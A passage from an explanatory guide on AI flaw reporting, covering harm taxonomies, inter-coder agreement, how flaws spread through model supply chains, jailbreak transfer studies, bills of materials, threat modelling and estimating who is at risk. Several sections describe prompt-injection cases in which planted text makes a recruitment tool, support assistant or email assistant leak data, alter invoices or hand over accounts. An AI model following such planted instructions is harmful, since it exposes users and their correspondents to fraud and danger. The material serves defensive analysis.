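Hoffmann and Frase suggest privacy as a category in their general framework, but the adapted version omits it. They prioritized harmful content, differential treatment, and violations of rights or democratic norms, partly because these were common in the database and relatively easy to assess. Without a privacy category, one coder might record a privacy leak as a violation of human rights while another recorded nothing. The adapted version also does not distinguish actual from potential intangible harm, so a bias found in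 testing would be recorded the same way as one that had affected applicants for six months.

But the adapted version captures the economic damage well. It defines financial loss to include being unable to get something monetary, so it can cover wages a woman never earned because the model ranked her too low.

If a database accepted only one label per report, the coder would have to omit either the leak or the ranking. The researcher can avoid this by filing two reports, which also makes sense because the flaws need different repairs.

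### How reliably coders agree

A classification is of little use if two people who read the same report choose different labels. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

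Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models code the same sample of incidents, and repeated this three times. The models' agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.88 and 0.90 for MIT's 24 subdomains. It was lower for who suffered the harm (0.76 to 0.83) and for whether the harm arose from the system's capabilities, people's interaction with it or its wider effects on society (0.73 to 0.80). Agreement varied most for the organisation that had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84).

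These are good results, but both models belong to Anthropic's Claude family and may make the same mistakes. The stronger model also reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents. That figure combines all the labels, so agreement on an individual label could be lower.

There is less evidence about human coders. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users can apply their taxonomies reliably. Abercrombie and colleagues ran nine rounds of tests in early 2024, producing over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. They measured agreement with a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and revised definitions that caused disputes. But all the coders came from the group writing the taxonomy, and newcomers may find it harder to use.

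Hoffmann and Frase found from about 100 annotated incidents that coders disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. People might disagree about whether this was just an inconvenience or caused the referee or the fans emotional distress. A clearer definition could make coders more consistent, but someone would still have to decide how much distress counts as harm.

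### Translating between schemes

A report often has to pass between organisations that use different schemes for classifying harm, and Longpre and colleagues found that the information does not translate easily from one scheme to another. For example, the AI Incident Database refers to CSET's taxonomy, while AIAAIC and the OECD each developed their own.

Some distinctions are lost because one scheme has broader categories. AIAAIC records lost earnings and environmental damage separately, but the OECD puts both under (d), since Perset and Aranda treat financial loss as harm to property. Readers therefore can't tell from the OECD label alone which kind of harm occurred.

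In other cases, the original label lacks a fact that the new scheme requires. AIAAIC's defamation category covers both people and organisations. Under the OECD definitions, damage to a person's reputation is a human rights harm, but damage to a company's reputation is harm to property. A coder who sees only the word "defamation" cannot choose between them. The category for harm to an election may also depend on the country, because some countries treat elections as critical infrastructure and others don't.

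Allmendinger and colleagues had a similar problem when they grouped MIT's subdomains under Shelby and colleagues' categories. They could not assign "discrimination" directly to a category, because it was representational harm if the incident affected a group or society, but allocative harm if the damage was economic.

Datasets can use the same term but define it differently. The AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited its support assistant as deployers of the system. Allmendinger and colleagues use the definition in the European Union's AI Act and count only Meta as a deployer. If someone merged the two datasets without checking the definitions, the attackers would appear to share responsibility for running the assistant.

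Broader categories can also change a study's results. Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had warned investors about the type of risk behind 1,901 incidents. When risks were classified by MIT's 24 subdomains, half the incidents had no matching warning before or after they occurred. With MIT's seven broader domains, the share fell to 42%, and when a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, it fell to 26%. The companies' warnings were the same in all three comparisons, but the broader categories allowed a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers to match an incident that damaged the whole information ecosystem.

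It is therefore safest to send a plain description of all four facts along with the labels, and to name the scheme and version each label comes from. The recipient can then classify the flaw from the description instead of converting someone else's label.

### Harm to individuals, groups and society

If the recruitment model reveals an applicant's health details, it harms an identifiable individual. Its bias against women, however, can be obvious across the group but impossible to prove for any one woman. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply, and the model shortlists 200 men but only 150 women. About 50 women have missed the shortlist because of the bias, but nobody can tell which women they are.

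Harm to a group can also consist of many small burdens. Shelby and colleagues cite research in which speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Correcting one wrong word takes a few seconds, but people whose speech is often transcribed wrongly have to keep repeating themselves or change the way they speak.

Societal harm extends beyond the people who interact with a system. If most employers in a profession used the same model biased against women, fewer women would reach senior posts, and younger women might not apply. Shelby and colleagues point out that people often feel such harms indirectly, and that the harms need not come from a single incident. Abercrombie and colleagues likewise distinguish a decline in one person's health from damage to public health, although the two often occur together.

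Most severity scales measure how badly an event hurts the people involved. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for instance, uses a language model to rate incidents from "negligible" to "catastrophic" in 13 categories of harm. MIT acknowledges that the scale misses harm that builds up across many events, such as workers losing their jobs to automation. A "negligible" rating may also mean only that nobody reported harm in that category.

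Adding up individual harms is a poor way to measure societal harm. If a faulty assistant wastes one minute for each of ten million people, the total is about 19 years, but nobody has suffered anything like losing 19 years of life. Some societal harms can't be measured by adding up individual losses at all. When false stories lead half a country to reject an election result, the country may lose its peaceful way of changing governments, even though each voter may lose very little.

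A scale for societal harm would be just as misleading for measuring harm to individuals. A single death makes an incident serious under the OECD definitions, but it would rate very low on a scale that measured only disruption to society, because one death rarely threatens a society's ability to function.

Perset and Aranda partly address this by allowing several small incidents to add up to a serious one. But a developer who handles reports one at a time may miss the connection and dismiss each as minor. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add separate measures of severity and spread to their framework. Academic researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues said severity ratings must distinguish individual from societal harm.

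A single rating would not be enough, because a flaw can do severe harm to individuals but little to society, or the reverse. Consider a recruitment model that leaks applicants' files and ranks women unfairly low. The leak could be devastating for an applicant whose employer learns of an illness, but it would have little effect on society if it exposed only a few files. The ranking might only slightly reduce each woman's chance of getting one job, but it could do great damage if a whole profession used the model.

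## Finding which systems and organisations share a flaw

The company with the biased recruitment model probably did not build it. Suppose it rents the tool from a vendor that started with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. The vendor fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on past hiring decisions. Other vendors may have adapted the same model. If the bias came from the original model and the researcher tells only this company, dozens of similar products might remain biased. But if the bias came from this vendor's hiring records, a warning to everyone who uses the original model would be a false alarm.

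The researcher can narrow down the source of the flaw by running the same CVs through the original model and other versions adapted from it. If they all rank women lower, the flaw probably comes from the original model or its training data. If only the vendor's version does, it probably arose during fine-tuning. If the vendor's version ranks people fairly when tested on its own, the flaw is probably in the surrounding product, such as the instructions it gives the model.

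### Who can act along the chain

Each party in the supply chain can repair some flaws and only reduce the damage from others:

| Party | Can repair | Can only mitigate | May not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset publisher | The data, for future training | Flaws in models already trained on it, by warning people | Which models used the data |
| Base model developer | The base model, in a new version | Flaws in copies and adapted versions already in use | Who has adapted the model |
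| Fine-tuner | Flaws from its own training | Flaws in the base model, through further training | What data the base model learned from |
| Hosting platform | Its own software | Flaws in the models it hosts, by labelling or removing them | Where downloaded copies went |
| Application builder | The instructions, filters and permissions around the model | Flaws in the model, by filtering its output or choosing another | The model's ancestry |
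| Deployer | Its own settings | Flaws in the product, by restricting or stopping its use | Which model the product contains, or that it contains one |

The gaps in the last column are large. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined about 152,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. They could link only about 40,000 to an identifiable training dataset, even when they counted datasets listed for the models each was derived from. Among applications built on models with complete copyright notices, only 5.75% had kept the model's notice, so a deployer can rarely rely on these notices to find out which models a product contains.

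### Flaws inherited from a shared component

A model inherits from another if its developer starts from the other model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses this test, which excludes models that copy only an architecture or code. Developers can fine-tune the weights, merge them with those of other models, or quantise them, which means storing them less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

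The resulting families can be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the declared relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants in a tree of five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, so a search that stopped at the first generation would have missed the other 128.

These trees include only relationships that developers declare. Hugging Face has a field for the base model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. More than 60% of models have no documented parent, according to earlier research cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Laufer and colleagues found that documentation also shrinks down the family tree, with a parent's model card about twice as long as its child's on average. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40.0%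 of model publishers and 45.3% of model users named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing lineage.

If the base-model field is empty, there are other places to look:

- **The model card.** *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested cards without their metadata and found the correct base model in the remaining text in 54.3% of cases. The rate is probably lower for models whose makers never declared a parent.
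- **Public code.** Searching for a model's exact name turns up projects that load it, but not private ones.
- **The weights.** Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a small sample of a model's weights with those of known base models. It identified the right parent for all 13 adapted models in their test and made no false matches. This was a small test by the tool's own developers, and other researchers have shown that people can disguise a model's weights.

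Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. Private models can also leave gaps in a lineage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), for instance, assumes that no intermediate model is missing, but a company may have fine-tuned a model privately and published only a later version.

The best evidence of how inherited flaws spread concerns unsafe model files. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, for example because opening the file could run hidden code. They found the following:

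| Where the flagged models appeared | Number |
|---|---|
| Public code repositories | 5,040 |
| Software packages from those repositories | 185 |
| Models adapted from flagged ones | 419 |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 1,239 |

One text classifier, distilbert-student, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 further models. Only four of the 24 had moved to a safer file format, and most of the others had never been scanned.

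These figures measure possible exposure. A project can mention a model without ever loading it, and the model with the most references in the study was a dummy that developers use for automated tests. But the search could not cover private code, where most companies would use these models.

### Flaws that transfer between independently built models

A model inherits its parent's file format unless somebody changes it, but whether it inherits its parent's behaviour is harder to predict. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small language models to find out how much a shared ancestor matters. They gave all the models the same kind of safety training, then tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model. They counted a jailbreak as reliable if it worked on a model at least 90% of the time.

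| What two models shared | Correlation between the prompts that broke them | Reliable jailbreaks that were also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same training data, but separate training runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Two models adapted from the same base therefore had nearly the same weaknesses. The 75% figure looks low next to a correlation of 0.984 partly because the cut-off is strict. A jailbreak that works 18 times in 20 on one model and 17 times in 20 on the other counts as not carrying over.

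Training a new model on the same data gave it noticeably different weaknesses, so a list of shared datasets is a poor way to predict which models share jailbreaks. Yet more than half of the reliable jailbreaks carried over between models trained separately on different data. That figure probably overstates the risk for competing commercial products, because these models had the same design and the same safety training. They also had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

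*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) studied models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with up to 70 billion parameters. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another if it was strong against the first and if the two models processed text in similar ways. Training one model on another's answers made the two more similar and increased transfer between them. Models distilled in this way may therefore share the original's weaknesses, even though the connection isn't visible in their weights.

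Attacks can transfer more readily from robust models to weak ones than the other way round. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections against AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. Injections that succeeded against GPT-5, the most robust model tested, also succeeded against the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a much less robust model. The percentages are dated because newer models have replaced these, but the asymmetry makes sense, since an attack that gets past strong defences will usually get past weak ones. A finder who breaks a robust model should therefore suspect that many others are vulnerable, but after breaking a weak one, it is better to test a few others before raising a general alarm.

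Unlike an inherited flaw, a transferable flaw can't be repaired for everyone by a common supplier, so each developer has to test and fix its own model. But according to Longpre and colleagues, those who receive AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default.

### Flaws in how a product connects a model to tools

The recruitment tool's other flaw, the leak, has two causes. The model follows planted instructions, a weakness many models share, and the vendor chose to let it read every applicant's file. The vendor can remove the second cause by giving the model access only to the file it is assessing.

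A flaw of this kind affects the product's customers but not necessarily anyone else who uses the model. The attack on Meta's support assistant worked because the assistant could attach a new email address to an account. A company whose assistant used the same model but lacked that ability would not have had the problem, while a rival using a different model might have, if its assistant could also change account details without a proper identity check. To find similar cases, a finder should look for products that give a model the same permissions, whichever model they use.

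The search widens if the vendor did not write the connection itself. When many products use the same plug-in to connect a model to email, a mistake in the plug-in is a flaw they all inherit. The plug-in's maintainer can repair it at the source, but each product's builder still has to install the new version.

### Bills of materials and exploitability statements

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a product. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, companies can search their SBOMs for it instead of inspecting every product. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from several countries updated the basic fields an SBOM should contain, in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026). The fields apply to all software, but Australia's cybersecurity centre, ASD's ACSC (2026),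 notes that AI systems may need more.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has proposed what to add for AI. Its guidelines are voluntary and cover models, datasets and infrastructure, among other things. Three of the proposed entries are especially useful for tracing flaws:

- **Lineage** names the model from which the developer fine-tuned or distilled this one, and any known descendants. It helps to find inherited flaws.
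- **A hash**, a short code calculated from a file's contents, identifies exact copies of a model.
- **Data flow** describes how information moves between the system's components and to outside services. It can reveal which tools a model can reach.

A bill of materials is limited by what its author knows, so if a vendor does not know its model's parent, the lineage entry will be empty or wrong. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) argues that AI bills of materials will remain theoretical until there is a reliable way to recover missing records. Even a complete and accurate list would not reveal a jailbreak that transfers between two models with no component in common.

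Component lists also produce false alarms, because a product can contain a flawed component without being exposed to the flaw. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement addresses this by giving a product's status for a particular vulnerability as "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation".

Suppose the recruitment tool's bill of materials lists an old text classifier, and a researcher finds that the classifier's file can run hidden code when a program opens it. The vendor replaced the classifier last year but kept the file in case it needed to return to the earlier version. After checking that nothing in the current product can open the file, the vendor publishes this statement:

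| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Recruitment tool, version 3.2 |
| Vulnerability | Opening the classifier's file can run hidden code |
| Status | Not affected |
| Justification | Vulnerable code not in execute path |

Customers can now turn to more urgent problems, although the statement would become false if the vendor restored the old classifier. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022, now archived) gives a similar example from ordinary software. Applications that used the encryption library OpenSSL only to generate random numbers were not vulnerable to Heartbleed, because they never ran the faulty code.

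The document lists four other reasons for "not affected": the component is missing, the vulnerable code is missing, an attacker cannot control the code, or built-in protections block the attack. It also stresses that a VEX statement is only its author's assertion, which customers may reject.

These reasons for declaring a product "not affected" suit flawed files and code better than flawed behaviour. CISA accepts protections as a reason only if they completely prevent exploitation by known methods. A prompt injection filter that stops most planted instructions does not meet that standard, so the accurate status for a product that relies on one is "affected", with a description of what the filter does.

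### Open-weight copies cannot be recalled

The provider of a hosted model can switch off a flawed version for everyone, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better one and ask people to use it. Hugging Face can remove the original page, but copies stay on people's computers, and nobody has a complete list of who holds one. People had downloaded distilbert-student more than 655,000 times. One project can download a model repeatedly, so the number of users may be different, but contacting all of them is not feasible.

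A hash helps to find exact copies of a model, but fine-tuning or quantising the model changes its hash. To adopt a corrected base model, owners of adapted versions have to repeat their own training and tests, and some will no longer have the data. The CERT Coordination Center points out that an AI system can be hard to update if it depends on a specific version of someone else's model.

If an early version of a model helps users write malware and the next version refuses, criminals can keep using the early one. A new release therefore protects people who use the model in good faith but does little for the criminals' potential victims. The developer's best chance to prevent harm from flaws that enable misuse is before it releases the weights.

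### When many organisations rely on one model

Sharing a model can also make failures happen together, even if they are no more frequent. Imagine 50 insurers that each use an AI model to process claims, and each model has a 2% chance of failing in a given week. On average, one insurer has a failure each week. If the models fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same week is less than one in a million. If all 50 insurers use the same model and every failure affects all of them, the average is still one insurer per week, but each week there is a 2% chance that all 50 stop processing claims.

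Real organisations fall between these extremes because they use different versions, instructions and filters. The independent case also assumes that the models' weaknesses are unrelated, but experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that even separately trained models share many weaknesses.

A company may not notice how much it depends on one model. Claude, for example, is also built into products such as the programming tool Cursor, so a company with two different suppliers can be using the same model through both. A company that keeps a second supplier for emergencies should ask both which models theirs are derived from, since the backup could be another fine-tuned version of the model that failed.

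## Working out which people are at risk

Once a finder knows which products share a flaw, they need to work out which people it could hurt. The products' users are a starting point, but they are rarely the only people at risk. For example, an email provider might offer an AI assistant that summarises a user's inbox, finds old messages and drafts replies. A researcher discovers that the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, because instructions planted in a stranger's email sometimes make it forward private messages to the stranger. The provider knows which users have switched the assistant on, but their inboxes also contain other people's information. A doctor's inbox might contain patients' test results, and a journalist's might reveal who leaked a document.

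To find everyone at risk, the researcher can start with users, then consider people who don't use the assistant but whose data or interests it affects, and finally look at groups and institutions. For each, the researcher records how harm could reach them, who might want to cause it, whether they could protect themselves and how they could get redress:

| Who | Route to harm | Likely adversary | Can they protect themselves? | Redress |
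|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the assistant | It forwards their messages | Fraudsters looking for passwords and invoices | Yes, by switching it off, if someone warns them | They can complain to the provider |
| People who write to them | Their emails are among the forwarded messages | The same fraudsters | No, they can't tell who uses the assistant | Unlikely, because they may never hear of the leak |
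| People mentioned in emails, such as a doctor's patients | A forwarded email contains their details | Blackmailers | No | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Survivors of domestic abuse | A forwarded email contains their new address | A former partner | Only partly, because relatives' inboxes may also contain the address | Nobody can make the address secret again |
| A newspaper | Its sources stop trusting it | A government looking for the sources | Yes, by banning the assistant at work | It can make a claim under its contract, but may not win back its sources |

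The people least able to protect themselves often have no connection with the provider. Someone who writes to a user of the assistant cannot switch it off as the user can. If the provider warned only its users, it would miss most of the people whose messages could leak.

Some flaws can harm people without an adversary. If a recruitment model ranks women too low, for example, the researcher would look for the applicants whom the model treats worst. Redress is also difficult, because rejected applicants can't challenge the ranking unless they know that an AI system produced it.

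Research on AI privacy often doesn't identify who is at risk. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) examined four earlier surveys of privacy attacks on generative AI. None explicitly identified who was responsible for a leak, who was at risk and who benefited.

### Starting from the system

Engineers usually look for threats by examining the system itself. In the method described in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a team draws a diagram of the system's main components and the data that flows between them. The team marks trust boundaries, such as the one between the public internet and a private network. It then checks each part of the diagram for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE:

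| Threat | Meaning | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | An email pretends to come from the user's bank |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Planted text makes the assistant alter the account number in a draft invoice |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | An attacker denies triggering the leak, and the provider has no record to prove it |
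| Information disclosure | Leaking data to the wrong people | The assistant forwards private messages |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading the system | Thousands of long emails stop the assistant from working |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers without permission | A stranger who could only send the user email can now read the user's inbox |

STRIDE would help a team find this flaw, since the assistant both leaks data and gives a stranger new powers. But the method is less useful for finding out whom the leak would hurt. Microsoft recommends holding a session with people of varied backgrounds, and lists engineers, product owners, security analysts and skilled testers, but no one who uses the system or whose data it holds. Microsoft also tells the team to record the consequences for users, but the team has to imagine them.

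LINDDUN is a similar method for privacy. *Threat Models over Space and Time* (2023), a case study of encrypted messaging apps, used it alongside STRIDE because some threats to privacy are distinct from threats to security. A LINDDUN team also starts from a data-flow diagram, then looks for seven types of threat:

- **Linking:** connecting pieces of data to learn more about a person or group.
- **Identifying:** working out who someone is.
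- **Non-repudiation:** being able to prove that a person said or did something.
- **Detecting:** discovering that a person is involved by observing the system.
- **Data disclosure:** collecting, storing or sharing too much personal data.
- **Unawareness and unintervenability:** failing to inform people about the use of their data or give them control over it.
- **Non-compliance:** breaking laws, standards or good practice.

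STRIDE and LINDDUN conflict on non-repudiation, which a Microsoft chart lists as a property that a secure system should have and LINDDUN treats as a threat. A shop wants proof that a customer placed an order, but someone who has sent a journalist secret documents may need to be able to deny it. If the email provider keeps a full log of the assistant's actions, it can investigate attacks more easily, but the log could also help a government identify the source. Engineers can't settle this from a diagram, because it depends on who uses the assistant and what they have to fear.

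Liao and colleagues adapted LINDDUN to generative AI. Three researchers first applied the ordinary version to a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holidays and company policy, and found 127 privacy threats. The team then extended LINDDUN using these findings and a review of published attacks. The new version covers, for example, false personal information that a model generates and others believe, and chatbots that interfere with people's personal decisions. The team tested it on a more powerful assistant that can book travel, order food and write messages, and found 98 threats, only nine of which depended on the additions.

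Most of the privacy problems in this assistant therefore fitted existing categories. But the test is weak evidence that the new version finds everything important. The team that designed the new version also ran the test, and two industry practitioners reviewed the results, but there were no outside participants. The count would miss any threat that none of these experts thought of.

Published attacks are also a poor guide to what could go wrong. Of the papers that Liao and colleagues reviewed, 45% studied systems that leak information to their own users. Only 13% studied AI agents that expose a user's data to outsiders, as in the email example.

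### Asking the people affected

In human-centred threat modelling, people describe the risks they face and how they respond to them. Usman and Zappala's *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") derives a framework from 78 papers published between 2018 and 2023. The framework covers a person's circumstances, the threats they perceive, what they do to protect themselves, and what they think works or needs to change.

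For example, a survivor of domestic abuse might explain that she fears her former partner, who knows her sister, will find her new home address, so she uses an email account he doesn't know about. When asked whether this keeps the address secret, she might point out that it is also in her sister's inbox. An engineer could see from a data-flow diagram that the assistant can read the sister's inbox, but would not know that one message there could put someone else in danger.

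System-centred threat modelling relies on experts who understand the technology, whereas in human-centred threat modelling, Usman and Zappala argue, people are the experts on their own situation and the researcher works as their partner. Most of the papers used interviews, but some researchers asked people to keep diaries or draw how they thought a device worked. Another group held workshops with migrant domestic workers to discuss threats and sources of safety, then produced a free guide to digital privacy and security.

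In *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers, 18 of them at academic institutions, about how they do this work. The interviews lasted 39 minutes on average. Two team members coded the transcripts together, and the team sent a draft to all the interviewees for correction.

The interviewees said much of the work happens before they ask any formal questions. Some attended community events or ran workshops to build trust. Others bought the devices they were studying because online information was outdated or superficial. Several warned against arriving with a fixed idea of a community's problems, because its members may be worried about something else.

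Direct questions about privacy often fail. One researcher asked participants what privacy meant to them and got almost no answer, although they had just spent 30 minutes describing behaviour that was clearly about privacy. Interviewers learned more by asking about bad experiences, uncomfortable situations or things people disliked about a system. Asking how people protect themselves also helps, because it reveals what they feel they need protection from.

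But people can't describe a threat they don't know about. One researcher met participants who used smart TVs without realising that the TVs were connected to the internet and could collect their data. Telling participants about such a threat may lead them to repeat the researcher's concerns instead of their own, and may frighten them without giving them any way to reduce the risk. Usman and colleagues conclude that the best approach combines people's experience with the researcher's technical knowledge.

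All the study's interviewees worked in North America or Europe, and the team found some of them through personal connections. The interviewees also described their own work, so the study records what they believe is good practice but does not measure whether these practices uncover more threats.

People can't comment on a flaw that a finder is keeping secret until a repair is ready, but the finder can ask about the consequences without revealing the flaw. A domestic abuse charity, for example, can answer "What would happen if a stranger could read your clients' email?" without knowing about the planted instructions. A typical disclosure period of 45 to 90 days also leaves little time to build trust. It is better for the developer to do this groundwork before releasing a product, while a finder can rely on published studies and organisations that already know the people affected. Those organisations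 have their own interests, and some of the interviewees felt pressure to produce the results that a partner organisation wanted.

### Testing methods for finding harms

There is little evidence about which of these methods works best. Usman and colleagues point out that human-centred researchers have no standard way of reporting what happens after a study, such as whether anyone adopts its recommendations. It is therefore hard to tell whether their research makes people safer.

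An early evaluation of LINDDUN shows what a better test might measure. *Designing Privacy-aware Internet of Things Applications* (2017) describes how three groups, totalling eight people, used the method on an electronic health system or a smart electricity grid. The evaluators measured how many of the threats the groups identified were correct, how many threats the groups missed, how many valid threats they identified in a given time, and how easy they thought the method was to use. Three privacy experts also analysed the smart grid independently, so the evaluators could check whether LINDDUN itself omitted anything important. The measures are sensible, although eight people are too few to establish how the method would perform elsewhere.

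They would also suit language models, which can suggest possible victims and harms within seconds. *PILLAR* (2024), for example, presents an AI-powered tool for privacy threat modelling with LINDDUN. Many of a model's suggestions could be implausible, and even a long list could omit the most serious threat. A finder can use a model's list to decide whom to ask and what to ask about, but should not count a suggested harm as confirmed until someone with relevant experience has checked it.

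Other methods cover only one part of the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *UsersFirst in Practice*, evaluate a list of threats that helps organisations find privacy notices and choices that fail to support users. The list would be useful for checking a claim that users can protect themselves by switching the email assistant off, since the setting offers little protection if users can't find or understand it.

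### Factors that raise a person's risk

At-risk users face greater digital threats than most people because of what they do, who they are, where they are or whom they are with. Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021) wrote *SoK*, another systematisation of knowledge, to help designers who are told to consider such users but face dozens of groups with different needs. They searched 6,428 conference papers from 2016 to 2020, added some from other sources, and selected 85 for analysis. These covered 31 categories of people, including activists, refugees, children and emergency room staff.

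The analysis produced ten factors that increase the threats people face or the resulting harm. In the table below, the first three come from society, the next three from relationships, and the last four from personal circumstances. The middle column gives examples from the research, and the right column applies the factors to AI with invented examples.

| Factor | Example from the research | AI flaw that could cause harm |
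|---|---|---|
| Legal or political | Undocumented immigrants in the US fear that the government monitors their social media | A chatbot leaks conversations about immigration status |
| Oppression or stigmatisation | Attackers threaten to reveal that someone is transgender | A chatbot shows one user's questions about gender to another user |
| Social expectations and norms | Families expect women in South Asia to share their phones | An assistant mentions a woman's earlier questions while a relative is using her phone |
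| Relationship with the attacker | Abusers have access to a partner's accounts and know personal details | A support chatbot hands over an account to anyone who knows such details |
| Reliance on a third party | Refugees share passwords with their caseworkers | Planted text makes a caseworker's assistant forward the passwords |
| Access to other at-risk users | Attackers target journalists to reach their sources | An email assistant forwards a source's messages |
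| Prominence | National political campaigns attract more focused attacks than local ones | An image generator makes fake sexual pictures of a candidate |
| Lack of resources or time | People with little money use old phones that no longer receive security updates | The developer repairs the flaw only in an app that these phones can't run |
| Unmet accessibility needs | Some older people with cognitive impairments can't remember whether they made a purchase | Planted text makes a shopping assistant buy things for an attacker |
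| Access to a sensitive resource | Emergency room staff can open medical records | A planted instruction makes a hospital assistant send records to a stranger |

The factors can also combine. Many transgender people face abuse, but attackers are more likely to single out a prominent transgender activist. Abuse survivors with little money find it especially hard to protect their digital lives. Someone who struggles to remember passwords may share them with a carer, and a flaw in either person's assistant could then expose those passwords.

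A single factor may be enough to put someone in danger, as when an abusive former partner is determined to find them, so a finder shouldn't treat the number of factors as a measure of danger. Warford and colleagues also warn that a missing link between a factor and a group in their table means only that the papers they analysed did not report one, so the risk may still exist.

The framework is particularly useful for checking whether people can follow safety advice. During the Sudanese revolution, US sanctions prevented one social media platform from recognising Sudanese phone numbers, so activists could not turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. In another study, low-income residents of New York used apps to buy cheaper food even though they suspected the apps were insecure. Advice to stop using an AI assistant might fail for similar reasons if someone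 depends on it to read letters in a foreign language or apply for benefits.

The research has gaps that matter for AI. Most of the papers predate widespread use of AI assistants, and they focus heavily on Western countries, especially the US. The framework focuses on increased threats to digital safety, usually from an attacker. It includes some harm from biased algorithms, such as misgendering transgender people, but it was not designed to identify everyone a model might treat unfairly. A job applicant with an unusual career might have none of the ten factors and still be rejected because a recruitment model misreads their CV.

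### Estimating how many people a flaw could hurt

Imagine that the email provider has 2,000,000 users and 10% have switched the assistant on. The researcher guesses that attackers will send planted instructions to 0.1% of these accounts over the next year, and that 30% of the attacks will succeed. The expected number of compromised accounts is:

2,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.001 × 0.30 = 60

If each compromised inbox contains messages from 150 people, the leaks could expose up to 60 × 150 = 9,000 other people. The number would be lower if some of them wrote to more than one of the 60 users. But the calculation leaves out people mentioned in the emails, such as a doctor's patients.

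The average user has a 0.003% chance of losing an account's contents, or about one in 33,000. But the risk isn't evenly spread. Suppose 1,000 of the users are journalists, and attackers target 5% of the journalists who use the assistant. If journalists are as likely as anyone else to have switched it on, and the attacks succeed equally often, the expected number of compromised accounts is:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5

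The expected victims include 0.15% of the journalists, a rate 50 times the average. Journalists make up 0.05% of users but 2.5% of the expected victims.

If the attacks succeed or fail independently, an expected count of 1.5 means there is about a 78% chance that at least one journalist's account is compromised. But a government might send the same email to a whole newsroom, and the attacks would then tend to succeed or fail together.

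The four inputs are not equally reliable. The provider can look up how many users it has and how many have switched the assistant on. The researcher can estimate the success rate by testing. If 30 of 100 test emails work, the 95% interval is about 22% to 40%, although real attackers may write better or worse emails than the researcher. By contrast, the share of users whom attackers will target is little more than a guess. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

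| Input | Starting value | Plausible range | Compromised accounts | Other people exposed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts attacked | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% | 6 to 600 | 900 to 90,000 |
| Success rate | 30% | 22% to 40% | 44 to 80 | 6,600 to 12,000 |
| Correspondents per account | 150 | 50 to 500 | 60 | 3,000 to 30,000 |

Doubling any input doubles the estimated number of people exposed, but the attack rate adds the most uncertainty because the researcher knows so little about it. Even if more testing narrowed the range for the success rate, the estimate would still vary a hundredfold. Better data on the attack rate may be hard to get. One researcher told Usman and colleagues that even a big technology company can't see enough of the internet to measure how common many threats are.

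The estimate for journalists depends on a guess about how many use the assistant. If they are short of time and 30% use it, the expected number of compromised accounts rises from 1.5 to 4.5. If most distrust it and only 2% use it, the number falls to 0.3.

A single average can also make a repair look better than it is. Suppose the provider adds a filter that blocks mass emails but misses those written for a particular target. If it stopped every attack except those on journalists, the expected number of compromised accounts would fall from 60 to 1.5. The provider could report a 97.5% reduction, although the journalists would be in as much danger as before.

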